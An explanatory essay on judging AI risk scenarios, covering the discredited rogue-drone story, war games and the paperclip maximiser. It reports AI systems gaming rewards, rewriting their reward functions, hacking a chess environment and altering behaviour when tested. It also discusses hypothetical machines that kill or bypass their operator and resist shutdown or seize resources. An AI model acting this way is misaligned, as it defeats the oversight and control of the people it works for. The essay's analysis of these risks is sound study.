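# Rebutting the details of AI risk scenarios without rebutting their mechanisms

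## What it means to rebut a detail rather than a mechanism

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often explain them with a story in which a particular machine does something terrible, and the story makes clear why. Critics often respond by showing that some detail of the story is false or far-fetched. The rebuttal succeeds if the whole argument depends on that detail, but if the detail was only there to make the story vivid, the danger remains about as likely as before. Much of the public dispute about AI risk is over which kind of detail a critic has rebutted. Hardly anyone now disputes the facts of one small case, a story about a military drone that spread worldwide in June 2023 and was discredited within a day or so.

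### The drone and its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air and space combat in London in May 2023. The society's account of the event, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported his talk as describing a simulated test. In the test, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final go or no-go. The system had been trained with points for destroying missiles, and it earned none when the operator said no. Hamilton said it "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then docked points for killing the operator, and the drone started destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

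In the heading above the passage, Robinson and Bridgewater asked whether Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was already here. News outlets then reported the story. The Daily Beast put the label "SKYNET IS COMING" on its article, *U.S. Air Force's AI-Controlled Drone Test Goes Wildly Off the Rails*, and presented the episode as a simulated test that a senior official had revealed.

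On 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the rogue drone came from a thought experiment outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had run any such simulation, and in Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) she complained that people had taken the colonel's remarks out of context. Nobody seems to have found out who devised the thought experiment. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) pointed out that outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force may have run, but that no evidence for the incident remained once the original source had backtracked.

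Hamilton told the society that the Air Force had never run the experiment, but that it had no need to run it "to realize that this is a plausible outcome". The debunkers were right that the event never happened. Whether the outcome is plausible is a separate question, and the evidence on it does not come from the Air Force.

AI systems do exploit badly specified goals. In this behaviour, usually called reward hacking, a system collects the reward or score without doing what the people who set the task wanted. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found reward hacking in more than 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks, and that the models showed awareness that their users would not have wanted it. The rate was 0.7% on METR's general set of tasks, so the behaviour depends heavily on the task.

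Cheating on an engineering task is still quite different from attacking one's supervisor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that comes closer. Researchers trained language models on a series of environments, each easier to game than the last, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, and further training against gaming made it rarer but did not eliminate it. The review rates the evidence on reward hacking as a consistent but weak signal, because the training conditions were artificial and it is uncertain how often models would do this under natural ones. The evidence therefore gives good support to the part of Hamilton's story where the system chases points, but little to the part where it interferes with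 the people in charge.

### Sorting the parts of a scenario

A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what causal steps, and under what conditions. A *scenario* is one concrete story in which a threat model plays out, with names, dates, technologies and events filled in. Hamilton told a scenario. The threat model behind it concerns *misalignment*, which means an AI system's pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *core mechanism* of a threat model consists of the causal steps that every version of it needs. For the drone there are four:

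1. Training rewards the system for something countable (destroyed missile sites) that stands in for what its operators want.
2. A human can intervene, and the intervention costs the system reward.
3. The system has some means of preventing the intervention.
4. Through trial and error in training, or through planning, the system finds that means and uses it.

Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores seven points, while one that kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites scores ten. If the trainers subtract five points for killing the operator, that plan scores only five, which is worse than obeying. But they haven't set a penalty for destroying the communication tower, so a drone that destroys the tower and then all ten sites still scores ten. Killing the operator and destroying the tower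 are two *routes*, or particular ways the harm could come about. Penalizing one route doesn't remove the drone's reason to look for another.

The calculation does not depend on missiles. A delivery robot that earns points per parcel would have the same reason to disable its stop button. This is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

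An *incidental detail* is a part of a scenario that can be replaced with a plausible alternative without changing the conclusion. A *load-bearing assumption* is a part without which the conclusion follows only in a weaker form or not at all. The *substitution test* distinguishes the two by replacing the disputed detail with a plausible alternative and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The following example applies the test to the detail that the Air Force denied.

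- **Fix the conclusion.** An AI system that learns from a score may act against its supervisor when supervision costs it points.
- **Name the disputed detail.** The US Air Force watched this happen in a simulation.
- **Replace it.** Somebody outside the military imagined it, which is Hamilton's corrected version.
- **Retrace the mechanism.** None of the four steps mentions the Air Force or a simulation, so each is as credible, or as doubtful, as it would have been had nobody ever told the story.
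- **Check the conclusion again.** It still follows from the steps.

The claim that this could happen therefore didn't depend on the Air Force's involvement, but the claim that it *had* happened did, and many people who passed the story on in the first days of June were making that second claim. Readers who became more worried because they took the story for a test result should have returned on 2 June to their earlier opinion. We can't tell whether a detail is incidental until we have fixed the conclusion, and a fair amount of the confusion in such disputes comes from people changing the conclusion from one sentence to the next.

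The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator...* (2023) raised a stronger objection than the denial. It asked how a system that needed human input before any lethal strike could have fired on its operator, unless it could rewrite its own parameters. In the sum above, the drone gains from the operator's death only if silence counts as permission. If the weapon stays locked until somebody says yes, the drone earns nothing once its operator is dead or the tower is broken. The story as Hamilton told it therefore depends on the permission rule. The broader conclusion survives in a weaker form, because a system in that position still gains by obtaining a yes it should not have, for instance by reporting a harmless building as a missile site. That scenario is much less dramatic and calls for different precautions.

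### What a false story can still support

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish two uses of particular cases, and the distinction fits the drone closely. An *example* establishes a rule that the audience does not yet accept, while an *illustration* serves "to strengthen adherence to a known and accepted rule", as quoted in ICAR's *Example*, an entry from a French research laboratory. They add that an example must be factually beyond dispute, whereas an illustration may be doubtful so long as it strikes the imagination. The Roman handbook *Rhetorica ad Herennium* similarly contrasts testimony, which establishes that a statement is true, with example, which makes the statement's nature clear, as *Is There A Topical Dimension To The Rhetorical Example?* (2002) explains.

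On 1 June the drone story served as a real example of a trained system exploiting its score, but after the correction it could only illustrate how that might happen. Someone who already believed that trained systems do this had lost only an example, and could accurately say that the debunking changed nothing about their position. For a doubter whom the story had persuaded, it changed everything, because the story was their only reason to believe it.

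Some critics of autonomous weapons kept using the story as an example after it turned out that the event had not happened. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (2023), Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, quotes one response saying that the case "nevertheless shows the urgent need for international law" on autonomous weapons. An event that did not happen cannot show such a need. Wood also points out that the story is a poor fit for the critics' demand, because they were asking for human control and the imaginary drone was under human control.

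Hamilton had only a thought experiment, but the philosopher of science John Norton holds, in *Thought Experiments in Einstein's Work* (1991) and later papers, that thought experiments are arguments. They posit a hypothetical situation and include details that the general conclusion doesn't depend on. Galileo, for example, asks us to imagine a heavy stone tied to a light one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair is heavier than either stone and should fall faster still. The argument can be restated for bodies in general, without the stones or the string, and it is exactly as persuasive as its premises. Other philosophers, including James Robert Brown, think a few thought experiments give a kind of insight that no argument captures, but Hamilton's drone scenario can be understood without that view.

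Restated in Norton's way, the drone argument depends on a premise left unstated in the story, that a system trained on a score will behave as though it were maximising that score, even by actions unlike anything its trainers had in mind. Unlike the missile sites and the tower, the maximising is not a particular in Norton's sense. A system that learns purely by trial and error would learn to shoot the operator only if it happened to do so during training and its score rose as a result. A system that plans would need some model of how the operator affects its score. Either could happen, and Hamilton assumed that one of them would when he said the Air Force had no need to run the experiment. Readers barely notice this gap in the argument because it is so easy to picture a drone that reasons like a resentful subordinate.

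### Broken steps and broken conclusions

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, explored the difference between refuting a step and refuting a conclusion in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue first published in 1963–64. In it, a teacher and his pupils discuss Euler's theorem that the number of corners of any polyhedron, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is two (V − E + F = 2). For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In the teacher's proof, he removes one face, stretches the rest flat, cuts it into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time. He says each of these removals leaves V − E + F unchanged. A pupil then takes a triangle from the middle of the network, which removes a face but no edges or corners. The total changes, so the teacher's claim about each removal is false, but this doesn't show that the theorem is false.

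Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample. The step as the teacher stated it is false, but the theorem is still true of the cube. The teacher repairs the proof by working inward from the boundary. Another pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4 instead of 2. This is a *global* counterexample because it contradicts the theorem itself, so repairing steps in the proof won't help.

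The War Zone also asked why the drone's designers would dock points for an attack on friendly forces when they could make one impossible by geofencing (barring the system from acting inside set areas). Geofencing supplies a local counterexample. If the operator's position is off limits, the step "the drone shoots the operator" fails, but the conclusion that the system gains by escaping the veto still stands, because the drone could destroy the tower instead. A global counterexample would be a system that learned from a score, lost points through supervision, had the means to prevent it, and left its supervisor alone.

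Some evidence partly counts against the mechanism itself, in which AI systems game their goals. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, set models to play chess against a much stronger opponent. *Every Model Cheats* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hacked the chess environment in 88% of runs, while older chat models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when researchers nudged them. On another benchmark, the newest Claude models exploited the task in 0% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, in 13.9%, and hardening the test environment cut exploits by 87.7%. These figures refute any claim that AI systems *always* game their goals, but they do little to rebut the claim that some will, which Hamilton called only "plausible".

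The analogy with mathematics is limited because most claims about AI risk concern what is likely. One hollow cube refutes a theorem about all polyhedra, but a single well-behaved system can only make such a claim somewhat less likely. Refuting one step in a scenario should also lower belief in the harm, even when the step can be repaired, by an amount that depends on how many other routes to that harm remain and how plausible they are.

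Wood also argues that even if the simulation had taken place, weapons testing exists to find behaviour of this kind, and a drone that fired on its operator would fail its review and go back to the engineers. He thus accepts the mechanism, and even names the underlying alignment problem (getting a system to act in line with its operators' goals and values), but he denies that the behaviour would reach the battlefield or that anyone should halt development because of it. His argument depends on testing, which has a weakness. *Every Model Cheats* notes that models able to detect an evaluation may adjust their behaviour to it, and a test that the system can recognise is poor evidence of how it will behave in the field. This worry seems remote for the relatively simple drone in Hamilton's story, but much less so for the most capable language models.

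### Weak men

A *straw man* is a position that a critic has distorted to make it easier to refute. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that a critic can cheat without distorting anything. The critic picks the weakest argument that someone on the other side has actually made, refutes it fairly, and then treats the whole side as refuted. They call this the *weak man*. It is harder to spot than a straw man because every quotation is accurate.

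It would be a straw man to accuse Hamilton of reporting a real death, since he spoke of a simulation throughout, and a weak man to conclude from his correction that worries about misaligned AI are *Terminator* fantasies. Full Fact did neither. Its article only rated one viral claim and found no evidence for it, and refuting a bad argument is useful when it is misleading large numbers of people. The only mistake would be to infer from the refutation that the broader worries are unfounded. Defense One ended its report of the denial by mentioning that industry leaders had recently signed a letter about a "risk of extinction" from AI, and the Air Force's statement neither supports nor undermines that letter.

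People can also abuse the complaint of weak-manning. Those who spread the drone story as proof can't fairly object when others treat it as their proof. If a movement promotes its most vivid story to the public but calls it "just an illustration" whenever someone examines it, the story persuades people without being tested.

### Disagreement about what is load-bearing

The sorting becomes harder once the two sides disagree about the mechanism itself. Hamilton thought the outcome plausible without mentioning kill switches, locked weapons or forbidden zones, so he must have regarded these as engineering details. The journalists at The War Zone thought they needed to know about them before believing any of it. ICAR describes the general pattern, in which people who argue from a case often do not know beforehand whether a feature of it is essential or accidental, so each side claims whichever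 suits it.

An example from palaeontology is Marcellin Boule's study of a Neanderthal skeleton, published from 1911, which described the species as brutish, shuffling and unable to stand up straight. This picture lasted for decades. In 1957 two anatomists, William Straus and A. J. E. Cave, showed that arthritis had deformed the skeleton. Boule had mistaken one old man's deformity for a trait of the species, and correcting him required re-examining the bones, since reflecting on the concept of a Neanderthal could not have revealed the error.

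A scenario about future AI can't be checked against physical evidence, so calling one of its details "incidental" can assume what is at issue. Suppose a proponent says that a disputed detail was only an example and that a capable system would have found some other way. This is true if another way exists and the system is clever enough to find it. But a critic may doubt both of those things, in which case the critic was attacking the mechanism, and the proponent has only repeated the disputed claim. Critics make the reverse mistake when they call a detail essential without having looked for a substitute. The substitution test, which asks whether something else could play the same role, offers some protection, provided that whoever proposes a substitute names a specific one and lets the other side examine it as hard as the original. The substitute also has to be plausible in its own right,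 and an elaborate one seldom is, because each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

In larger scenarios, the contested parts are more consequential than a communication tower. Many involve *superintelligence*, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and some involve a *fast takeoff*, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within a short time, such as days or months. Critics who find a fast takeoff implausible tend to think that ruling it out also rules out the danger. Some proponents reply that a slow takeoff would end no better. A *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute, may then be whether a slow takeoff would leave people enough time to notice and correct a misaligned system. Neither side can settle that question by calling the speed a detail.

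## How planners treat disputed scenarios: the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002

Planners in companies and armed forces have argued over hypothetical scenarios for decades, and they expect many of the details to be wrong. Some people who warn about AI have borrowed their methods. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about very fast AI progress, compares itself to the US military's war games over Taiwan.

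### An oil shock with the wrong date

Pierre Wack ran the Royal Dutch/Shell department that studied the business environment from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they fail when managers most need them. His group first looked for *predetermined elements*, meaning events that have already happened (or almost certainly will) but whose consequences have yet to appear. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later. The planners treat everything else as uncertain and vary it from one scenario to the next.

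Wack's group based its oil scenarios on the self-interest of the exporting countries. It asked how much oil each country had and how much extra income it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a use for much more income. Saudi Arabia had the reserves but couldn't spend the money, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. Sooner or later the big exporters would do better by pumping less and charging more, while the United States, Europe and Japan were importing more every year. In September 1972 the group presented Shell's top management with scenarios in which the disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

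A critic who objected to the year 1975 would have been right, but a manager who kept building refineries for that reason would have made an expensive mistake. Wack also names two developments that could have delayed the shock: someone could have discovered reserves on a Middle Eastern scale in a place that could absorb the revenue, or the consuming countries could have seized the producers. Good evidence for either would have been an objection to the core mechanism.

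The date of the shock mattered for some decisions, so Wack's group varied it. They simulated a shock before, during and after an economic downturn, and wrote two "phantom" scenarios, with delays of five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. Shell also had its larger operating companies check their existing strategies against two versions of the disruption and a milder future in which the world muddled through. A strategy that does tolerably well in all of these futures doesn't depend on any one of them coming true.

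The Harvard Business Review (2013) understates the role of prediction in Shell-style scenario planning when it says the method "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack's group predicted a shock and warned governments about it, leaving open only when it would happen, how high prices would go and how everyone would react. If they had misjudged the exporters' interests, their scenarios would have been wrong whatever date they assumed. Wack was describing his own success twelve years afterwards, though he admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

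### The cost of detail

One of those scenarios, "three miracles," was meant mainly to stop managers from believing it. In it, oil stayed plentiful because every oil region turned out to have large new reserves, every producer sold as much as its customers wanted, and no war or accident interrupted supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of any one region yielding enough oil at 30%, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. If the regions are independent, the chance that two both yield enough is 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and the chance that three do is under 3%.

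Under the *conjunction rule*, the probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of B alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)), whether or not the events are independent. Adding an event to a story therefore never raises the story's probability, and nearly always lowers it.

Readers often judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric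 mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the two events together, even though every future that contains both events also contains the suspension.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely the break would be *given* an invasion, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the pair. People make the same error when they see both options side by side. When the researchers told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, 58% chose the second. This matters because one could object that no individual forecaster broke the rule, since each saw only one version, and a person who had forgotten about Poland might sensibly raise their estimate after a reminder.

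A storyteller can gain believers by adding details that make the story less likely to come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about advanced AI, complains about this habit in *Burdensome Details*. When a futurist describes an arms race with China, Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that the country will be China. The same question is fair when he or his allies tell stories about AI.

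Critics can misuse the rule too, by showing that one detailed story is very improbable and concluding that the harm it illustrates is also very improbable. Relations between Washington and Moscow could have broken down over Poland, Berlin, or something nobody had thought of, and the probability of a breakdown includes all of these. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A reader can therefore easily overrate the probability of the one story described and underrate that of the harm. Tversky and Kahneman consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

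### Players who fight the scenario

People who run emergency and military exercises commonly tell players not to "fight the scenario", meaning that players should accept the events they are given, however unlikely, and respond to them. Suppose a hospital is rehearsing for a flood and a manager objects that the river has never risen that high. The manager may be right, but if the group spends the morning discussing river levels, nobody will discover that the evacuation plan relies on a lift whose motor is in the basement. The rule saves time and stops people from escaping an awkward test by disputing its premises.

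Accepting a scenario as given can also protect a premise that makes the plan look good. If the organisers allow twelve hours' warning, the staff may get every patient out, but a real flood might arrive with only one hour's warning. The substitution test distinguishes an objection to the warning time from an objection to the river as the source of the flood. If a burst water main replaces the river, the lift still fails, but if the warning is cut to one hour, the evacuation may no longer succeed. Someone ought to raise the objection about warning time during the exercise, or at least before anyone writes up the results.

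### A fleet lost in ten minutes

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week war game that cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 service members, some at computers and some in live manoeuvres on American training grounds. According to its official report, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the game to assess "rapid decisive operations", a style of fast campaign, and several supporting concepts. One of these, operational net assessment, was an intelligence process meant to show commanders how the parts of an enemy's system fitted together and how the system would react to pressure. The game was set in 2007. The American side was Blue, and Red was an unnamed Gulf power that most people took for Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general and a known sceptic of the new concepts, commanded Red.

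Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs the exercise from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials. Blue sent Red an ultimatum ending in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first, once the carrier group was within range. Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The missiles overwhelmed the ships' Aegis defence system. Blue lost 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, in what Van Riper remembered as "five, maybe ten minutes".

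General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told the controllers to refloat the ships. He had troops waiting at several bases for a live landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Nate Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, adds that an adjudicator ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare and restored all but four of the ships.

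Van Riper set out his complaint in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of it only after a request that took eleven years and a review by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive (2024). He wrote that from 29 July the exercise director sent orders straight to Red's chief of staff. Controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them, and they refused to let him use chemical weapons. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four disputed islands, they scripted the surrender of two. Zenko reports that Kernan told Van Riper he was "playing out of character". In effect, Kernan was accusing him of fighting the scenario, though Kernan had promised before the game that Red would be able to win.

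The organisers defended the war game as an experiment. Nextgov (2002) quotes General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguishing an experiment, which its designers can tinker with, from an exercise, which allows more "free play". This distinction justifies refloating the ships, since leaving thousands of troops idle for two weeks would have taught nobody anything and the restart did not erase what had happened on the first attempt. However, it doesn't justify counting Blue's later victory as evidence for Blue's concepts. Joint Forces Command agreed with Van Riper on this point, conceding in its own report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

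### Which faults the lesson depended on

Kernan had his own complaint about the sinking. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing that September, he explained that ships in the live part of the exercise had to keep to training lanes near the American coast. The computer moved their simulated counterparts to match, which put the fleet just off Red's shore when the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The ships' automatic defences were also off. The naval model had not been built for waters full of civilian traffic, and when the organisers turned the defences on, they started attacking commercial ships and aircraft.

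Both generals could be right, because they disputed different conclusions. Van Riper denied that Blue's victory showed the new concepts worked, while Kernan denied that Blue's defeat showed how a real fleet would fare. Most people concluded from Blue's defeat that a much weaker enemy can cripple an American carrier group by firing many missiles at once.

The refloating and the scripted orders don't change that lesson, since both came after the attack. The speedboats, which many retellings dwell on, don't matter much to it either. Van Riper's report lists small boats among the weapons that had "minimal effects", so a navy that prepared only for speedboats would have learned the wrong lesson. Officers still went back to the war game and its swarming speedboats after five Iranian patrol boats confronted American ships in the Strait of Hormuz in January 2008, according to a passage reproduced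 in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

A retired naval officer ran something close to a proper substitution test on a third fault. He had 30 years in surface warfare and had assessed the damage for Red, finding much heavier Blue losses than the four ships that the controllers allowed. It then emerged that the simulation had prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his results, as if Blue had stopped them all. This saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so dismissing the whole result because of that fault would have been a serious mistake.

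The recount can't resolve Kernan's two objections, though, because missiles from land and from ships did most of the damage, and greater distance and working defences would have affected those too. The obvious remedy was to rerun the attack with the fleet farther out and its defences on, and Kernan himself told the reporters that a simulation lets you stop, go back and redo things. Blue fended off later attacks after the restart, but Red was by then playing under tighter rules, so this doesn't settle the matter. The estimate of nineteen ships lost is for a fleet close inshore with its defences off, and nobody has shown that a fleet in its usual formation would lose nearly as many.

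A weaker version of the lesson still holds. Blue's campaign plan included securing the shipping lanes, which would probably bring some ships near a hostile coast even if the Navy preferred to keep its distance. Real crews in a crowded gulf would have to distinguish attackers from freighters, a problem the organisers had avoided by switching the defences off. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether the game wasn't supposed to test fighting in such waters. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said he didn't think so, but then asked why Blue's staff hadn't anticipated the danger.

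The staff failed to foresee Red's attack, and the lesson from that failure depends on neither of the disputed features. Cash, who could see both sides' preparations, said that the organisers knew Red was about to strike and wondered why the staff had "absolutely no idea". Operational net assessment, which was supposed to warn them, had "obviously" failed. Van Riper's report quotes a military assessment from 15 July, more than a week before play began, which noted Red training consistent with a near-simultaneous missile strike on a valuable American ship. Moving the fleet over the horizon would have saved ships, but it would not have made the staff any better at reading that warning. B. B. Bell, the Army general who commanded Blue, seems to have learned from this. He told Zenko that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and he estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to think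 like the enemy, in his later commands.

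## The paperclip maximiser and the robot that fetches coffee

The officers who designed Millennium Challenge wanted a realistic enemy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, cared much less about realism when he made up the best-known scenario about AI, in which a superintelligent machine turns the Earth into paperclips. He picked an arbitrary goal to show that a machine need not have humanlike motives. Critics have made fun of the paperclips ever since, though some have also raised objections that would apply whatever the machine made.

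### Four premises

Bostrom (2003) uses the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine then converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Most people retell the version from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the AI starts out managing production in an ordinary factory.

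*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published between the two examples, worked out the theory. An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means. Intelligence here is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Instrumental convergence allows some prediction of an agent's behaviour even when nobody knows its final goal. An agent that wants something to happen next year can usually do more about it if it still exists next year and still wants the same thing, and extra matter and computing power rarely make the goal harder to achieve.

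As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Independence: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Convergence: for most final goals, an agent does better if it acquires resources and avoids being switched off, so a capable agent has reason to do both.
3. Success: a capable enough agent gets these things even if people try to stop it.
4. Faulty goal: somebody builds such an agent with a final goal that leaves out something people need.

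Without the faulty goal, the other three premises show only that a disaster is possible. Bostrom points out in a footnote that independence concerns which minds are logically possible, not which are easy to build.

He himself replaces making paperclips with calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A machine that calculates pi needs processors instead of steel wire, but it has the same reason to take whatever matter is available. The factory is not essential either, since the 2003 version has none.

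The unlimited goal is harder to replace. Suppose the machine has to make only 32 paperclips and is 99.9% sure that it has done so. One more inspection would raise its confidence to 99.99%. If inspections carry no penalty, the machine does better by inspecting than by stopping, and it can always use more resources for further inspections. But if each inspection carries a penalty equal to losing 0.1 percentage points of confidence, the penalty outweighs the 0.09-point gain and the machine stops. Bostrom himself states the condition that inspections carry no penalty, and his book makes an exception for goals that penalise far-reaching effects on the world. So asking for a modest number of paperclips doesn't make the machine safe, but a small penalty on further action might.

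The story may also depend on the machine being alone. Bostrom's boldest claims concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He concedes that among agents of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the reasons for expansion in ways that nobody fully understands. The paperclips and the factory are incidental, but someone who imagines a dozen competing superintelligences needs a further argument to reach the same conclusion.

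### A survey about dates

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, answered Bostrom with a survey. In March 2016 the AAAI, a learned society for AI researchers, sent one question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published these results that September in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

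In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had missed the argument. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a breakthrough was near, and none of the four premises contains a date. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni treated that answer as a sign that Russell saw no threat. Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, but Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about them, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity on balance, or catastrophically.

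The arrival date of human-level AI does matter to a different conclusion, that people should work on the problem now, but a distant date isn't enough to refute it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) included a statement by two advocates of such work who expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start early because they thought the research would take several decades. To answer them, Etzioni would have had to argue that the research would be quick, or that nobody could usefully do it in advance.

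The 25% who answered "never" are more of a problem for Bostrom than the 67.5% who gave a late date, because the success premise is never met if nobody can build a superintelligence. The survey had only one question, so it doesn't record why they thought so. In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting a remark that likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he didn't address the argument about goals.

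### Understanding an instruction and caring about it

The psychologist Steven Pinker discussed the paperclip story in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He calls it and others like it self-refuting because they require designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI able to rewire brains "yet so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" through elementary misunderstandings.

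The complaint about the AI, if correct, would undermine the independence premise, because understanding what people meant would bring with it a wish to do it. But Pinker accepts independence a few paragraphs earlier, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In a 2020 conversation with Russell, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he described the orthogonality thesis as a fancy name for a distinction David Hume made. He is right that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but an agent weighs only the goals it has.

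Bostrom anticipates the complaint in his book. His machine may know that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is still the one they wrote down. Similarly, a tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislature intended, and that understanding makes the loophole easier to find. There is now some evidence from real systems too, since the models that METR caught exploiting their scoring showed awareness that users would not have wanted it.

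Pinker could make a better objection from the same material. In 2014 Bostrom supposed that programmers would have to define a concept such as happiness in computer code before the machine understood anything. Language models instead learn a usable concept of happiness from ordinary text before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and developers can use it to specify what they want. This makes some faulty goals less likely, including the crudest ones in Bostrom's book. But training may still not make the system act on the right concept. In reward hacking, for example, the system has been trained to pursue a score instead.

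His complaint about the designers is about the faulty goal. He told Russell that nobody builds a car just to get from A to B as fast as possible, since cars also have brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. But even a minor error in the goal could be disastrous if the machine has a decisive advantage over everyone else, according to a summary of Bostrom's book on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. The premise therefore doesn't require a company to give an untested machine one vague goal and freedom to act anywhere, which would certainly be strange. People disagree about how likely careful designers are to make a minor error and miss it in testing, and no thought experiment can settle that.

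Pinker also joked that human bodies are "a pretty crummy source of iron for paperclips", and that the world doesn't need a more efficient way of making them. Both remarks are true, but neither contradicts a premise of the argument. If the machine's goal were to calculate pi instead, the jokes would no longer apply and the argument would be as good or bad as before. Bostrom also argues that the machine might remove people because they could interfere.

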